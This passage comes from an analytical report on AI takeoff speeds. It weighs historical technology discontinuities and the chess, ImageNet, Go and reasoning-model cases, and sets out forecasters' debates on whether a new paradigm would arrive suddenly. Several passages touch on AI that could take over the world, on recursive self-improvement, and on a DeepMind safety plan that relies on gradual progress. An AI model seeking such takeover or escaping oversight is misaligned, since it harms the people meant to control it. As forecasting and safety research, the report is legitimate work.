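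Zhao and colleagues also found the split in continuous loss, so it isn't an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring. They saw it, for example, when they reset the last layer of a language model with half a billion parameters 80 times and retrained it each time to answer multiple-choice questions.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Each skill appeared abruptly, at a random point in training, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to. Larger models learned the skills sooner on average. A version of the model saved just before the change gained most of the skill when given the new attention patterns.

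So individual skills can appear suddenly, but a broad measure rises smoothly because it combines thousands of skills that appear at different times. These experiments used tiny models, though, and a few skills may matter far more than the rest.

Skills that appear suddenly also make a new paradigm harder to anticipate. According to work cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a simple formula can predict a model's accuracy from its compute once the model performs better than chance. If a small first version of a new paradigm still performs at chance, forecasters have no such trend to extend.

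### Which measures would show the jump

How dramatic two years of gains at once would look depends on the measure.

| Measure | Effect of a 400-fold edge |
|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Loss above the floor falls by 45%, if the scaling exponent is 0.1 |
| Benchmark index | Score rises by about 27 points |
| Success rate on work tasks | Rises from 70% to about 83% |
| Length of task at a fixed success rate | Grows about 470-fold |
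| Time people take with AI help | Falls by 16–29% |

The index figure uses the 13.3 points a year that Ivanov found for the best open models. The success rate and task length both come from Mertens and colleagues and describe the same improvement. Because success depends so little on task length in their data, a modest rise in the success rate corresponds to a very large increase in length. Reporting a two-year jump as a change in task length could therefore make it sound revolutionary, even though the change in success rate would seem routine.

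A sudden jump in capability would probably be easiest to see on a broad benchmark index. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158, so a 27-point jump would stand out. It might not show up at all on a single older benchmark such as MMLU. The newsletter Understanding AI reports MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Errors in the questions make it hard to score much above 93%, so even an infinite efficiency edge would add only about three points.

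Pretraining loss would measure a jump very precisely, but only if the new method also predicted text. Economic use would probably show it last and least clearly, since customers first need access to the system, and people who keep editing its work may cancel out much of the gain.

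## Historical cases: what happened when better methods arrived

New methods have replaced old ones many times, in AI and elsewhere, and the records of those changes show how often progress jumped. (Conversions and worked examples in this section are this report's own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

### The search for jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies in which progress might have jumped suddenly. It gathered them by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise. It has not finished investigating about fifty of them. The finished investigations cover 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis.

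They estimated expected progress by extending the average rate between the last record and an earlier one. When progress sped up, they usually waited until the third fast record before switching to the new rate. The first two records of a faster trend can therefore both count as jumps, which makes it harder to tell a jump from a change of slope.

AI Impacts found 63 events that put a trend at least ten years ahead. Ten of them were clear jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. The other 53 were smaller, or the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to be convincing. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one of the large, clear jumps, and on average these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

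Nuclear weapons increased explosive power per unit of weight by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. They used a source of energy that no earlier explosive had used, and the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion in 2018 money to develop them. They were not clearly better than ordinary explosives in power per dollar.

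The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put the speed of crossing 351 years ahead of its trend. The plane was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, which liners averaged only around 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Planes got faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record jumped to reflect all of that progress at once.

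Intercontinental missiles produced another jump, of about 500 years of progress, in 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots early on to cross the Atlantic. The first missile with that range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Someone could have predicted this by following the speed of rockets, but not by following planes alone.

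A new AI method's performance could jump in the same way. If a job requires ten skills, a system with nine of them may be useless for that job, however good it is at those nine. When its developers add the tenth, its results on the job suddenly reflect years of earlier progress on the others. The efficiency edge would not have grown suddenly, and the developers could have predicted the jump if they had tested the skills separately.

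Jumps were also much more common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well a product did its main job. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps in each of the sixteen single-feature trends and 0.3 in each of the six performance trends, where no jump was as large as a century of progress. Although six trends is a small sample, this is a reason to expect smaller jumps on a broad index of AI capability than on a single benchmark. Some famous inventions caused no jump on the obvious measure. Penicillin, for example, caused no jump of more than ten years of progress in US deaths from syphilis.

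### Why this gives no simple base rate

AI Impacts found a large jump in about a third of the technology trends it studied. It treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are, because people suggested these trends when they already thought something sudden had happened.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, which nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere read about each one and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. In 12 of the 50 (24%), the jump or possible jump was big. Sempere guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and so estimated that 4 in 50 technologies have a large, clear jump at some point.

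The judgements are open to dispute. Sempere's twelve include the transistor, because of a 1959 design that made integrated circuits possible, but a critic pointed out that computing power per dollar kept growing at almost the same rate around that date. An AI Impacts researcher compared the two lists and found some support for Sempere's guess. Seven of the big cases were on both lists, and AI Impacts had confirmed large, clear jumps in three of them. If that share applied to all twelve, the rate would be about 5 in 50.

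The same researcher warned that broad fields such as robotics contain many technologies, so there are many chances for one of them to jump. AI is also a broad field. A jump in diagnosing cancer would count as a jump in AI, but it would matter much less than a jump in the ability to do AI research.

Sempere gave AI a 30% chance of a large, clear jump and, if it has one at all, about a 2% chance of it happening in any given year. Sempere had adjusted the estimate by judgement, partly because GPT-3 had looked like a possible jump. Commenters replied that GPT-3's loss followed the existing trend, and Sempere was surprised mainly because OpenAI had spent so much so soon.

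The 30% base rate is also hard to apply to effective compute. A large jump means a century of progress at once, and if effective compute grows 20-fold a year, that is 130 orders of magnitude, which no new method will provide. We can't simply take a base rate for jumps measured in years of progress from technologies like bridges and ships and apply it to a field that improves this fast.

The size of a jump depends on what people measure, even for the same object. AI Impacts puts the passenger ship Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of the trend by tonnage, while Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts it about 40 years ahead by length. At 211 meters, it was nearly twice as long as earlier passenger ships, and nobody built a longer one until 1899. Sempere also calculated that Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of the trend in the time taken to travel around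 the world if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured in halvings of the time.

#### Ships, bombs and brains

In September 2021, several AI researchers debated whether this kind of history is useful for predicting AI. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, would start with about a 5% chance of a sudden jump, based on other technologies, and change it only for a specific reason. Shah compared this to guessing whether a stranger has a fake skeleton hidden at home. Most people don't, so a low estimate is sensible until you learn that the stranger runs a haunted house every Halloween.

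Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the base rate was nearly worthless. If someone in 1800 had learned that new physics would one day allow a bomb big enough to destroy a city, the history of boats and buildings would not have helped them estimate its power, which depends on how nuclear reactions work. He thought forecasters should reason about intelligence in the same way, starting from the fact that human intelligence has already transformed the world once.

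Shah agreed that entirely new physics would be a good reason to abandon the 5%, but didn't see an equivalent in AI. The brain did not look to Shah like a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network. Byrnes and Cannell disagree about much the same question. Someone who shares Byrnes's view that the brain uses a method nobody has discovered should give the history of other technologies less weight.

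Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the debate, thought history could still help. Even if ships have nothing in common with minds, it shows how often people make great leaps of insight and how often they exaggerate how much a new technology differs from an old one. These are facts about inventors and forecasters, so they could apply to AI whatever intelligence turns out to be.

### Chess programs: a step on a straight line

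Chess has one of the longest records in AI. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other under tournament conditions and publishes their Elo ratings. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* shows the best rating rising in a nearly straight line from 1984 to 2018. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released* puts the gain at around 50 points a year over four decades and attributes roughly half of it to faster computers.

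The most noticeable break is a four-year step in 2008. (Elsewhere, AI Impacts gives a bit over five years for 2007, apparently for the same step.) The association began testing some programs on much faster computers at the same time as a program called Rybka 3 overtook its predecessor. Other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also recorded a big rise when Rybka 3 appeared, so the program was clearly better.

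AI Impacts cites an estimate that the new computers added about 120 points. At 50 points a year, they account for 2.4 years of the four-year jump, which leaves about a year and a half for Rybka 3 itself.

Rybka 3's improvement came largely from the way Larry Kaufman tuned its evaluation function, the part of the program that estimates who is winning, so it was not a new paradigm. According to *The new chess world champion* (2014), Kaufman tuned it by playing large numbers of test games. He later joined a rival program, Komodo, which was at least as strong as Rybka by 2011. The trend then continued at about its old slope.

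DeepMind's AlphaZero was a much larger change of method, because it learned chess only by playing against itself. In a match published in December 2017, it beat Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That score implies a lead of about 100 points, or two years of progress at the usual rate. But the two programs ran on very different hardware, so the match doesn't show how much of the lead came from the method. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so it does not appear in the Swedish record.

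### AlexNet: the first year of a faster trend

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs that researchers used for a yearly object-recognition competition. In the first two competitions, in 2010 and 2011, every team got at least 25% of the images wrong. In 2012, a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics chips, and got 16.4% wrong.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates that AlexNet's jump equaled three years of progress at the earlier rate if progress is measured in percentage points, four if it is measured in proportional reductions in error, and six if it is measured in images per mistake. All three figures are below ten years. Two earlier competitions provide only one yearly gain to extrapolate from, which is too little data to tell which measure fits the trend best.

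Progress after AlexNet suggests a change of slope. AlexNet had cut the previous best error rate by at least a third in one year, and researchers then cut it by an average of about a third in each of the next three years. By 2015, the best error rate was 4.5%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. On a proportional scale, AlexNet's result is near the start of a new, steeper line. It looks like a jump only if we extend the slow line from 2010 and 2011. Progress slowed again after 2015, when few errors remained.

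Few people were working on the approach before AlexNet. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Fei-Fei Li's work on ImageNet strained her research budget for more than two years, while colleagues doubted that existing methods would benefit from so many pictures. ImageNet received little attention for its first couple of years. AlexNet's developers were therefore able to combine a large public data set with cheap chips before any big company had done so, an advantage that is much harder to get today.

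### AlphaGo: a better method and far more hardware

Computer Go improved slowly for a long time after the first program appeared in 1968. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs reached beginner level by 1987 at the latest and surpassed the best human in 2017, so they took more than 30 years to cross the human range.

Go players have kyu ranks, which count down to 1 as a player improves, followed by dan ranks, which count up. Handtalk was the leading program at the end of 1997. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* describes three games in which strong young players gave it a head start of 11 stones. Handtalk won two, which put it at around 6 kyu, the level of a moderately good amateur. By 2011, a program called Zen had reached 5 dan on the amateur scale, a gain of ten ranks in about 14 years.

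In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and combined them with the kind of search earlier programs used. The best rival programs then ranked at about 5 to 7 dan on an amateur server. If a professional such as Fan Hui was two to four ranks above them, AlphaGo's improvement equals about three to six years of earlier progress. This is a rough guess, since amateur and professional ranks are not evenly spaced. AI Impacts once listed Go as a particularly important case to check, but it is not among the completed case studies.

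People disagreed about how surprising AlphaGo's win was. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading Go programs, had expected it to take about another ten years. But in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only slightly too early. Progress then slowed, so someone extrapolating in 2014 would have been more surprised than Yamashita. Rival programs had also begun to improve quickly in the months before the win, because their developers had started using neural networks too.

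A large part of AlphaGo's advantage came from resources. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while a competing effort at Facebook had one or two. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program had used. Changing only the hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the distance between a strong amateur and a professional. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* cites AlphaGo as an example of a jump in investment rather than technology.

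Eliezer Yudkowsky instead saw it as evidence that a new algorithmic insight can suddenly raise ability above a smooth trend. Both readings are partly right. The networks improved play even on equal hardware, but no published comparison cleanly separates their contribution from that of the extra computers and people.

Progress stayed fast afterwards. In October 2017, DeepMind revealed AlphaGo Zero. Grace reports that it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May. That is a lead of about 360 Elo points, five months after the match. DeepMind again spent heavily. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* describes AlphaGo Zero as the largest AI experiment of its time and puts its cost at about $10 million.

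Go therefore had a step of a few years, followed by a much steeper trend. Few organizations had tried to build a strong Go program with a large budget, so we can't tell how large the step would have been if more had.

### Reasoning models: faster progress without a clear step

Reasoning models are the most recent case, and the one with funding and talent closest to today's levels. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Anson Ho estimates that they brought a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks, which would equal about nine months of progress at a rate of 20-fold a year.

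Developers scaled up the new training very quickly. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning at each step from o1-preview to o1 to o3. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, seven months after o1-preview, so the compute for this stage grew perhaps a hundredfold in that time. At the Transformer's early pace of 25-fold a year, it would have grown only about 6.5-fold. OpenAI could move this fast because it already had the computers and the new stage probably used only a small part of them at first. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of a company's training compute, it can't grow much faster than the total.

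Even with this rapid scale-up, the broadest measure of capability shows no obvious jump. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index until April 2024 and about 16 a year afterwards. A year after the change, the best models were about 8 points above the earlier trend, which is a year of progress at the old rate. They built up that lead over many releases, so progress became faster but did not jump.

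The change also came about five months before o1-preview. A fitted breakpoint can easily be a few months off, so the early date is only weak evidence against reasoning models as the main cause. The likely causes include more reinforcement learning, better post-training and improved computing infrastructure, with reasoning models as the most visible result.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined results from many benchmarks into one scale and extended the trend forward from September 2024. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model. Someone who knew nothing about reasoning models could still have made a fairly good forecast by extending the trend, though it would have slightly underestimated later progress.

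One explanation is that gains from the older approach were slowing just as the new one arrived. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits one S-shaped curve to the abilities of base models, which have not had reasoning training, and another to what reasoning adds. In this model, base models improved fastest in November 2024 and then began to slow, so reasoning supplied most of the later improvement. If that is right, reasoning prevented an overall slowdown, which is why the combined trend looked smooth.

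The paper's forecast has done badly. It predicted that the gains from reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026 and that overall ability would soon level off, but METR found in October that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. The paper may still be right that if past trends already include a breakthrough every few years, developers need another one just to stay on trend, and it would not appear as a jump.

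### Why the same edge used to be worth more years

The first nuclear weapons were about 2,250 times as powerful as the best earlier explosives. That jump equaled 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, because explosives had taken about a thousand years to become four times as powerful. If a new AI method increased effective compute by the same factor today, the jump would equal 2.6 years of progress at the current rate. Explosive power and effective compute are different things, but the comparison shows how much a jump's size in years depends on how slowly the old method was improving.

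The difference also matters within AI. Suppose computers doubled in speed every 18 months during the years of the chess record, and better programs contributed as much again. The effective compute of chess programs would then have grown about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how long the old method would take to improve 1,000-fold at different growth rates.

| Yearly growth in the old method's effective compute | Example | What an edge of 1,000 is worth |
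|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | A slow, mature technology | 72 years |
| 2.5-fold | Chess programs, on the assumption above | 7.5 years |
| 20-fold | Large language models at the rate used so far | 2.3 years |
| 400-fold | Large language models if progress has doubled | 1.2 years |

A ten-year jump in chess would have needed an efficiency edge of about 10,000-fold, compared with ten trillion-fold for language models. The lack of ten-year jumps in the AI cases is therefore weak evidence that large efficiency edges are rare. We can also infer little about the edge behind AlexNet's and AlphaGo's steps of three to six years unless we know how fast effective compute was growing in each field.

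Even a large edge need not produce a visible jump, since the Transformer's gains arrived gradually over a three-year scale-up.

Earlier investment seems to have made the jumps smaller, though four cases are too few to prove it. The two largest steps came in image recognition and Go, where small groups with modest budgets had set the previous records. Reasoning models arrived in an industry that was already spending billions, and the broad trend only became steeper. But fields with more money also tend to improve faster, so the same edge is worth fewer years of progress there. Well-funded fields may also have fewer large edges left to discover, and we can't separate these two effects using these cases.

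Paul Christiano made the second argument in the 2021 debate, which is that the more people have searched an area, the more work it usually takes to do much better. In an industry as big as machine learning, a small idea rarely has a large effect by itself. The Wright brothers could get far ahead because hardly anyone else was seriously trying to build a plane, and their first planes were worth little money. Yudkowsky replied that core research often does not benefit from more than about 50 people, and that a powerful method may have no earlier version that can do most of what it does. On that view, spending billions of dollars on scaling language models does little to prevent a surprise from a different method.

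Money alone could also cause a jump, as it partly did in Go. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* imagined that the United States had secretly run an AI Manhattan Project for five years, spending around $1 trillion when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Spending 10,000 times as much would have put the country slightly less than four years ahead, because the largest training runs were then growing about tenfold a year. If effective compute grew 20-fold a year, the lead would be about three years.

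## Arguments and forecasts: all at once or in pieces

A new approach with a 1,000-fold efficiency edge could come from one discovery or from twenty. If twenty discoveries contribute equally, each makes AI about 1.4 times as efficient, which equals about six weeks of progress when effective compute grows 20-fold a year. If researchers make one such discovery every three months and add each to their best models, effective compute grows about 80-fold a year for five years instead of 20-fold. Progress is then about one and a half times as fast, with no sudden jump. (Conversions and worked examples in this section are this report's own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

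The discoveries could also be very unequal. To cause a two-year jump, one of them would have to supply a factor of 400. If the total edge is 1,000, that leaves a factor of only 2.5 for the other nineteen combined. A larger total edge makes it easier for one discovery to cause a jump. Byrnes's estimate for brain-like AI implies a total edge of 600,000, which would leave a factor of 1,500 for the rest.

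### A slightly worse version first

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the case for gradual progress back to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. In February 2018, Paul Christiano revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world, and would add almost as much to economic growth and military power as the better version. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train one that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. The most powerful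 systems would therefore appear in a world that weaker ones had already changed.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to new methods in the 2021 debate with Yudkowsky and others. A new method usually starts out worse than the existing one and takes work to catch up. In a big field, people notice it and invest well before it overtakes, so forecasters can track both methods and estimate when the new one will pull ahead. Progress speeds up at that point because the new method is improving faster, but capability does not jump. The argument does not assume that language models will last, since Christiano thought AI might well look fairly different within 20 years.

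The argument assumes that the first working version of a technology arrives before the technology could have a very large impact. Christiano's example was Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming assistant, which was a far better demonstration than any earlier one but, in his view, still almost useless.

A commenter objected that the prediction depends on where you draw the boundary of a field. When the Wright brothers began, flight was a fairly crowded field if you count balloons and airships, but heavier-than-air flight was not. Similarly, AI is a crowded field, but a particular new learning method may not be. Christiano replied that the same objection would apply to solar panels, rockets and semiconductors. If obscure methods often suddenly overtook established ones, the history of those technologies would show it, and Christiano thinks such cases account for only a small share of progress.

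### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky agreed that weaker versions come first but thought this did little to settle whether capability would jump suddenly. He noted that the first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it actually did, and that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed of their successful plane.

The main objection is that a system with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that people have, but they have not built spacecraft that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Yudkowsky also knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

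Discussing chimpanzees in 2018, Christiano argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could rise sharply while the traits evolution did select for changed smoothly. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so he argued that usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that this gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution, but no evidence that it will. In his view, human evolution shows that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design can bring competence in a great many fields at once.

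Christiano's answer fits language models well, since developers optimize them for usefulness and the broad capability indexes have risen without an obvious jump. It is weaker for a method that nobody is yet trying to make useful, because its usefulness could change as abruptly as the primate brain's did.

Yudkowsky also objects that AI that improves AI could cross a threshold like the one in a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average and keeps growing if it leads to 1.001. Christiano expects AI to double the speed of the whole research field first, then double it again after perhaps another six months, then again after three. Either could be right even if nobody discovers a new paradigm.

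### Greenblatt's additions

In the 2025 reply to Byrnes, Greenblatt extended Christiano's argument to paradigms very different from language models. He argued that developers will run the inefficient early versions on large clusters and also combine them with whatever already works.

Greenblatt argued that almost any learning method allows some mixing of imitation (learning from examples of what people do) with reinforcement learning. The brain uses little imitation compared with a language model, but developers could train a brain-like AI on the best human-made data with 10²⁶ FLOP. The AI would then become useful earlier, while the new part of the method was still crude, and the gain would merge into the existing trend.

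Reasoning models developed roughly in this way. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview, and that the gains looked very continuous even though reasoning models were arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of their time.

Go is a less clear case. Before the strongest systems arrived, programs that used human heuristics and imitation were already not much worse than people. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human's level to far above the best player, if developers choose a suitable network for each budget. At a 20-fold increase a year, that is 1.1 to 1.9 years of progress, which is short but would give developers time to anticipate it.

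Greenblatt also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress. The gradual view implied that weaker systems would attract vast sums, while the sudden view implied almost nothing about investment. He estimates that this evidence favors the gradual view by about two to one. That would raise someone's confidence in gradual progress from 50% to 67%, but it wouldn't change the mind of anyone who was very confident in sudden progress.

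### Byrnes's case for a late surprise

Byrnes accepts that worse versions will come first, but expects them to look irrelevant. *Foom & Doom 1* bases this on a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that the human cortex uses and language models lack. Eight billion people share basically one brain design, and they can learn to do industrial design or operate an unfamiliar robot without anyone developing a new brain design. Byrnes expects one AI design to be equally general. Much of the field-by-field research that other forecasters expect people or AIs to do would then be unnecessary.

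Language models make a brain-like algorithm easy to overlook. They quickly pick up a great deal of human knowledge by imitating text, while a brain-like AI has to build its understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did with Go. It therefore gets little attention or money until it can do something language models can't. Byrnes thinks that anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring out essentially everything, would also have stopped it from getting that far.

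Byrnes therefore puts most of the work before the point where the new approach looks impressive, and only 0 to 30 person-years after it. Byrnes reads the scenario *AI 2027* as requiring millions of person-years to cross the same gap. Byrnes expects the change to take zero to two years, and fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years. At the low end, a single training run passes both thresholds, perhaps within the same week. Developers could choose to go more slowly, but Byrnes thinks this would delay the change by months at best.

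In early 2026, Byrnes compared the two kinds of AI to planes and rockets. A heat-resistant tile is a step toward a spacecraft, but it doesn't improve a plane. Similarly, anyone who judges new learning methods by whether they improve language models could dismiss an important component.

One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. Exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. Byrnes adds that researchers were confused for decades about how to infer cause and effect from data, until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

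Byrnes expects language models to help find the next paradigm only in the way search engines and programming libraries do. If they can search for better learning algorithms themselves, a breakthrough may come sooner. Greenblatt thinks automated research makes a large jump more plausible.

### Whether the parts work separately

One argument that a new paradigm would arrive in pieces comes from evolution. Evolution keeps small changes that help an animal at the time, so it must have built the brain from parts that were each useful on their own. A reader of the exchange suggested that the brain might contain 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover and each making an AI somewhat smarter. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AI that was incredibly expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker. The reader conceded that one innovation could still supply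 most of the value.

Another reader replied with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed it step by step from cruder machines that worked, but someone who takes a modern one apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who study the brain are also copying a finished machine, so they may discover its parts in a different order from the one in which those parts evolved. The reader added that the design of a rat's brain may already include every fundamental insight. Evolution then needed many more changes to supply a larger brain with oxygen and protect it from cancer, while a programmer can make a program larger by changing one number and buying more chips.

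The steam-engine answer shows that useful parts don't guarantee useful intermediate versions. It applies less well if researchers invent the method by experiment, because they will tend to keep whatever improves results, as evolution did. It also assumes that nobody can put a newly copied part into a working system, such as a language model.

Byrnes doubts that this would help, because the cortex supplies the crucial ability and AI researchers already know about the brain's other useful components, such as feedback loops and ways of learning from reward. Byrnes also doubts that adding imitation would help a brain-like system. Suppose Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks what he means. A module that made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up would probably get in the way of her learning.

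Greenblatt replied that language models at their best do not use imitation this way. Training on miscellaneous computer code improves them in many other contexts, and people seem to learn from examples in a similar way, though with worse memories. His argument requires only that developers find some way to use human data, even if the brain's own algorithm could not use it. Nobody has built the brain-like half of the combination, so neither of them can test this.

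### The slow step

Byrnes's strongest challenge to the gradual view is to ask its defenders what would slow progress down. A brain-like AI could exceed people by having more neurons, running faster, copying itself and sharing what each copy learns. Christiano might say that developers will use these advantages early, to make up for other weaknesses. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that this requires a weakness mild enough to let the system do impressive things, but hard enough to fix that it would remain after hundreds of person-years of research. Byrnes can't think of one. If researchers get stuck on details, they can look them up in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

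Greenblatt suggests that efficiency would improve gradually, because it will take a while to get from a first version 1,000 times less efficient than the brain to one that matches it. Greenblatt thinks it possible but unlikely that an outline of how the brain works would be enough to make the remaining details clear, and points out that modern language models took many years to develop even though a 30-page guide could explain the core of one.

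How slow this step would be depends on how fast the new methods improve:

| Yearly improvement in the new methods | Time to become 1,000 times more efficient |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 26 years |
| 4-fold | 5 years |
| 10-fold | 3 years |
| 16-fold | 2.5 years |
| 32-fold | 2 years |

The 16-fold row applies if AI doubles the pace of fourfold progress, as METR judged it had done for overall progress at Anthropic. At that pace, Greenblatt's slow step takes only slightly longer than the maximum time Byrnes allows. But AI would presumably speed up the established methods too, and the new approach gains on them only if its methods improve faster.

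#### What language models suggest about the ceiling

During the exchange, Byrnes asked Greenblatt for a list of the improvements that had made language models more efficient. Byrnes's own attempt at such a list became *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose final section explains how this history relates to sudden progress.

Byrnes thinks that people working on a machine-learning problem quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, unless they switch to a different paradigm. Byrnes vaguely associates this view with Christiano, and contrasts it with the view that thousands of person-years of improvements remain, worth orders of magnitude in total. As evidence for the first view, Byrnes cites the slow improvement of language models' core learning method, which Byrnes estimates at about 30% a year. If a new paradigm also gets close to its ceiling quickly,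 its first impressive version will already be nearly as good as it can be.

Byrnes doesn't consider this strong evidence, and notes that other cases, such as image recognition, might look different. But the change would be faster still because the new paradigm, unlike language models, would not depend on training data and could skip the slow work of improving it. The new paradigm would also need little compute, so researchers could test ideas much more quickly. In July 2026, Byrnes added a note to the original essay saying that any long series of improvements in language models comes from their reliance on data and compute and would not apply to brain-like AI.

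A low rate of improvement could also mean that language models started near their ceiling, or that improvements are hard to find. If a new approach began 1,000 times below its ceiling and improved by 30% a year, it would need the 26 years in the table to reach it. Byrnes's evidence supports a sudden change only if the first impressive version starts close to the ceiling, which Greenblatt disputes.

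Byrnes's argument holds only if early versions of the new paradigm add almost nothing to language models and the version that finally beats them is already fairly efficient. If developers can profitably combine an early version with a language model, the gain comes in pieces. If the winning version is still very inefficient, it may overtake language models but then take years to build its full lead. Greenblatt's view requires early versions to be useful enough to attract money and large clusters, because spending on AI in general can't make progress gradual if it all goes to a different method.

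### A new paradigm that continues the old trend

Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even people who think AI needs a new paradigm should extrapolate from language models. He estimates when a new paradigm might arrive using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The Transformer was nine years old, so he puts the median wait for an equally important advance at nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gives a 25% chance that it comes within five years.

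The formula t/(t + n) reproduces these figures, where n is the age of the current paradigm and t is the number of years ahead. For the Transformer, at nine years old, the chance of a new paradigm within three years is 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter, because there are many more researchers than before and AI will help them. But a new paradigm may not bring a sudden jump in capability, since the Transformer caused no obvious one.

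Alexander expects the next paradigm to continue the old trend too. He argues that leading developers have no reason to risk anything else while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, until one works and progress resumes from where it stopped at about the same rate.

That is plausible if the new method is only slightly better than language models when developers turn to it. But Alexander points out that developers could quickly give it an enormous amount of compute, since the data centers already exist. If its edge were 1,000-fold by then, it would bring 2.3 years of progress within months. Companies that ignore a method until they need it also miss the chance to get its gains gradually.

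In early 2026, Byrnes became more cautious about the limits of language models. Byrnes admitted to being somewhat surprised by what they can do, and no longer says that they will "plateau", because they can keep improving in some ways forever. But Byrnes still expects that they can't keep building new knowledge on top of new knowledge for years, as people have done since prehistory. Byrnes also still expects the next paradigm to go from obscurity to radical superintelligence in a year or two, or less, even if AI does nothing to improve itself.

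### A safety plan that relies on small steps

Google DeepMind's safety work explicitly assumes that general AI capability will not make large jumps while inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this assumption "approximate continuity" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They set no limit on how fast AI can progress in calendar time, because they think AI might speed up research enormously.

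The assumption lets them test their safety methods on each generation of AI and correct mistakes before the next one. It also means they need to prepare only for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale. They acknowledge that if AI went in one step from today's chatbots to making all human work obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

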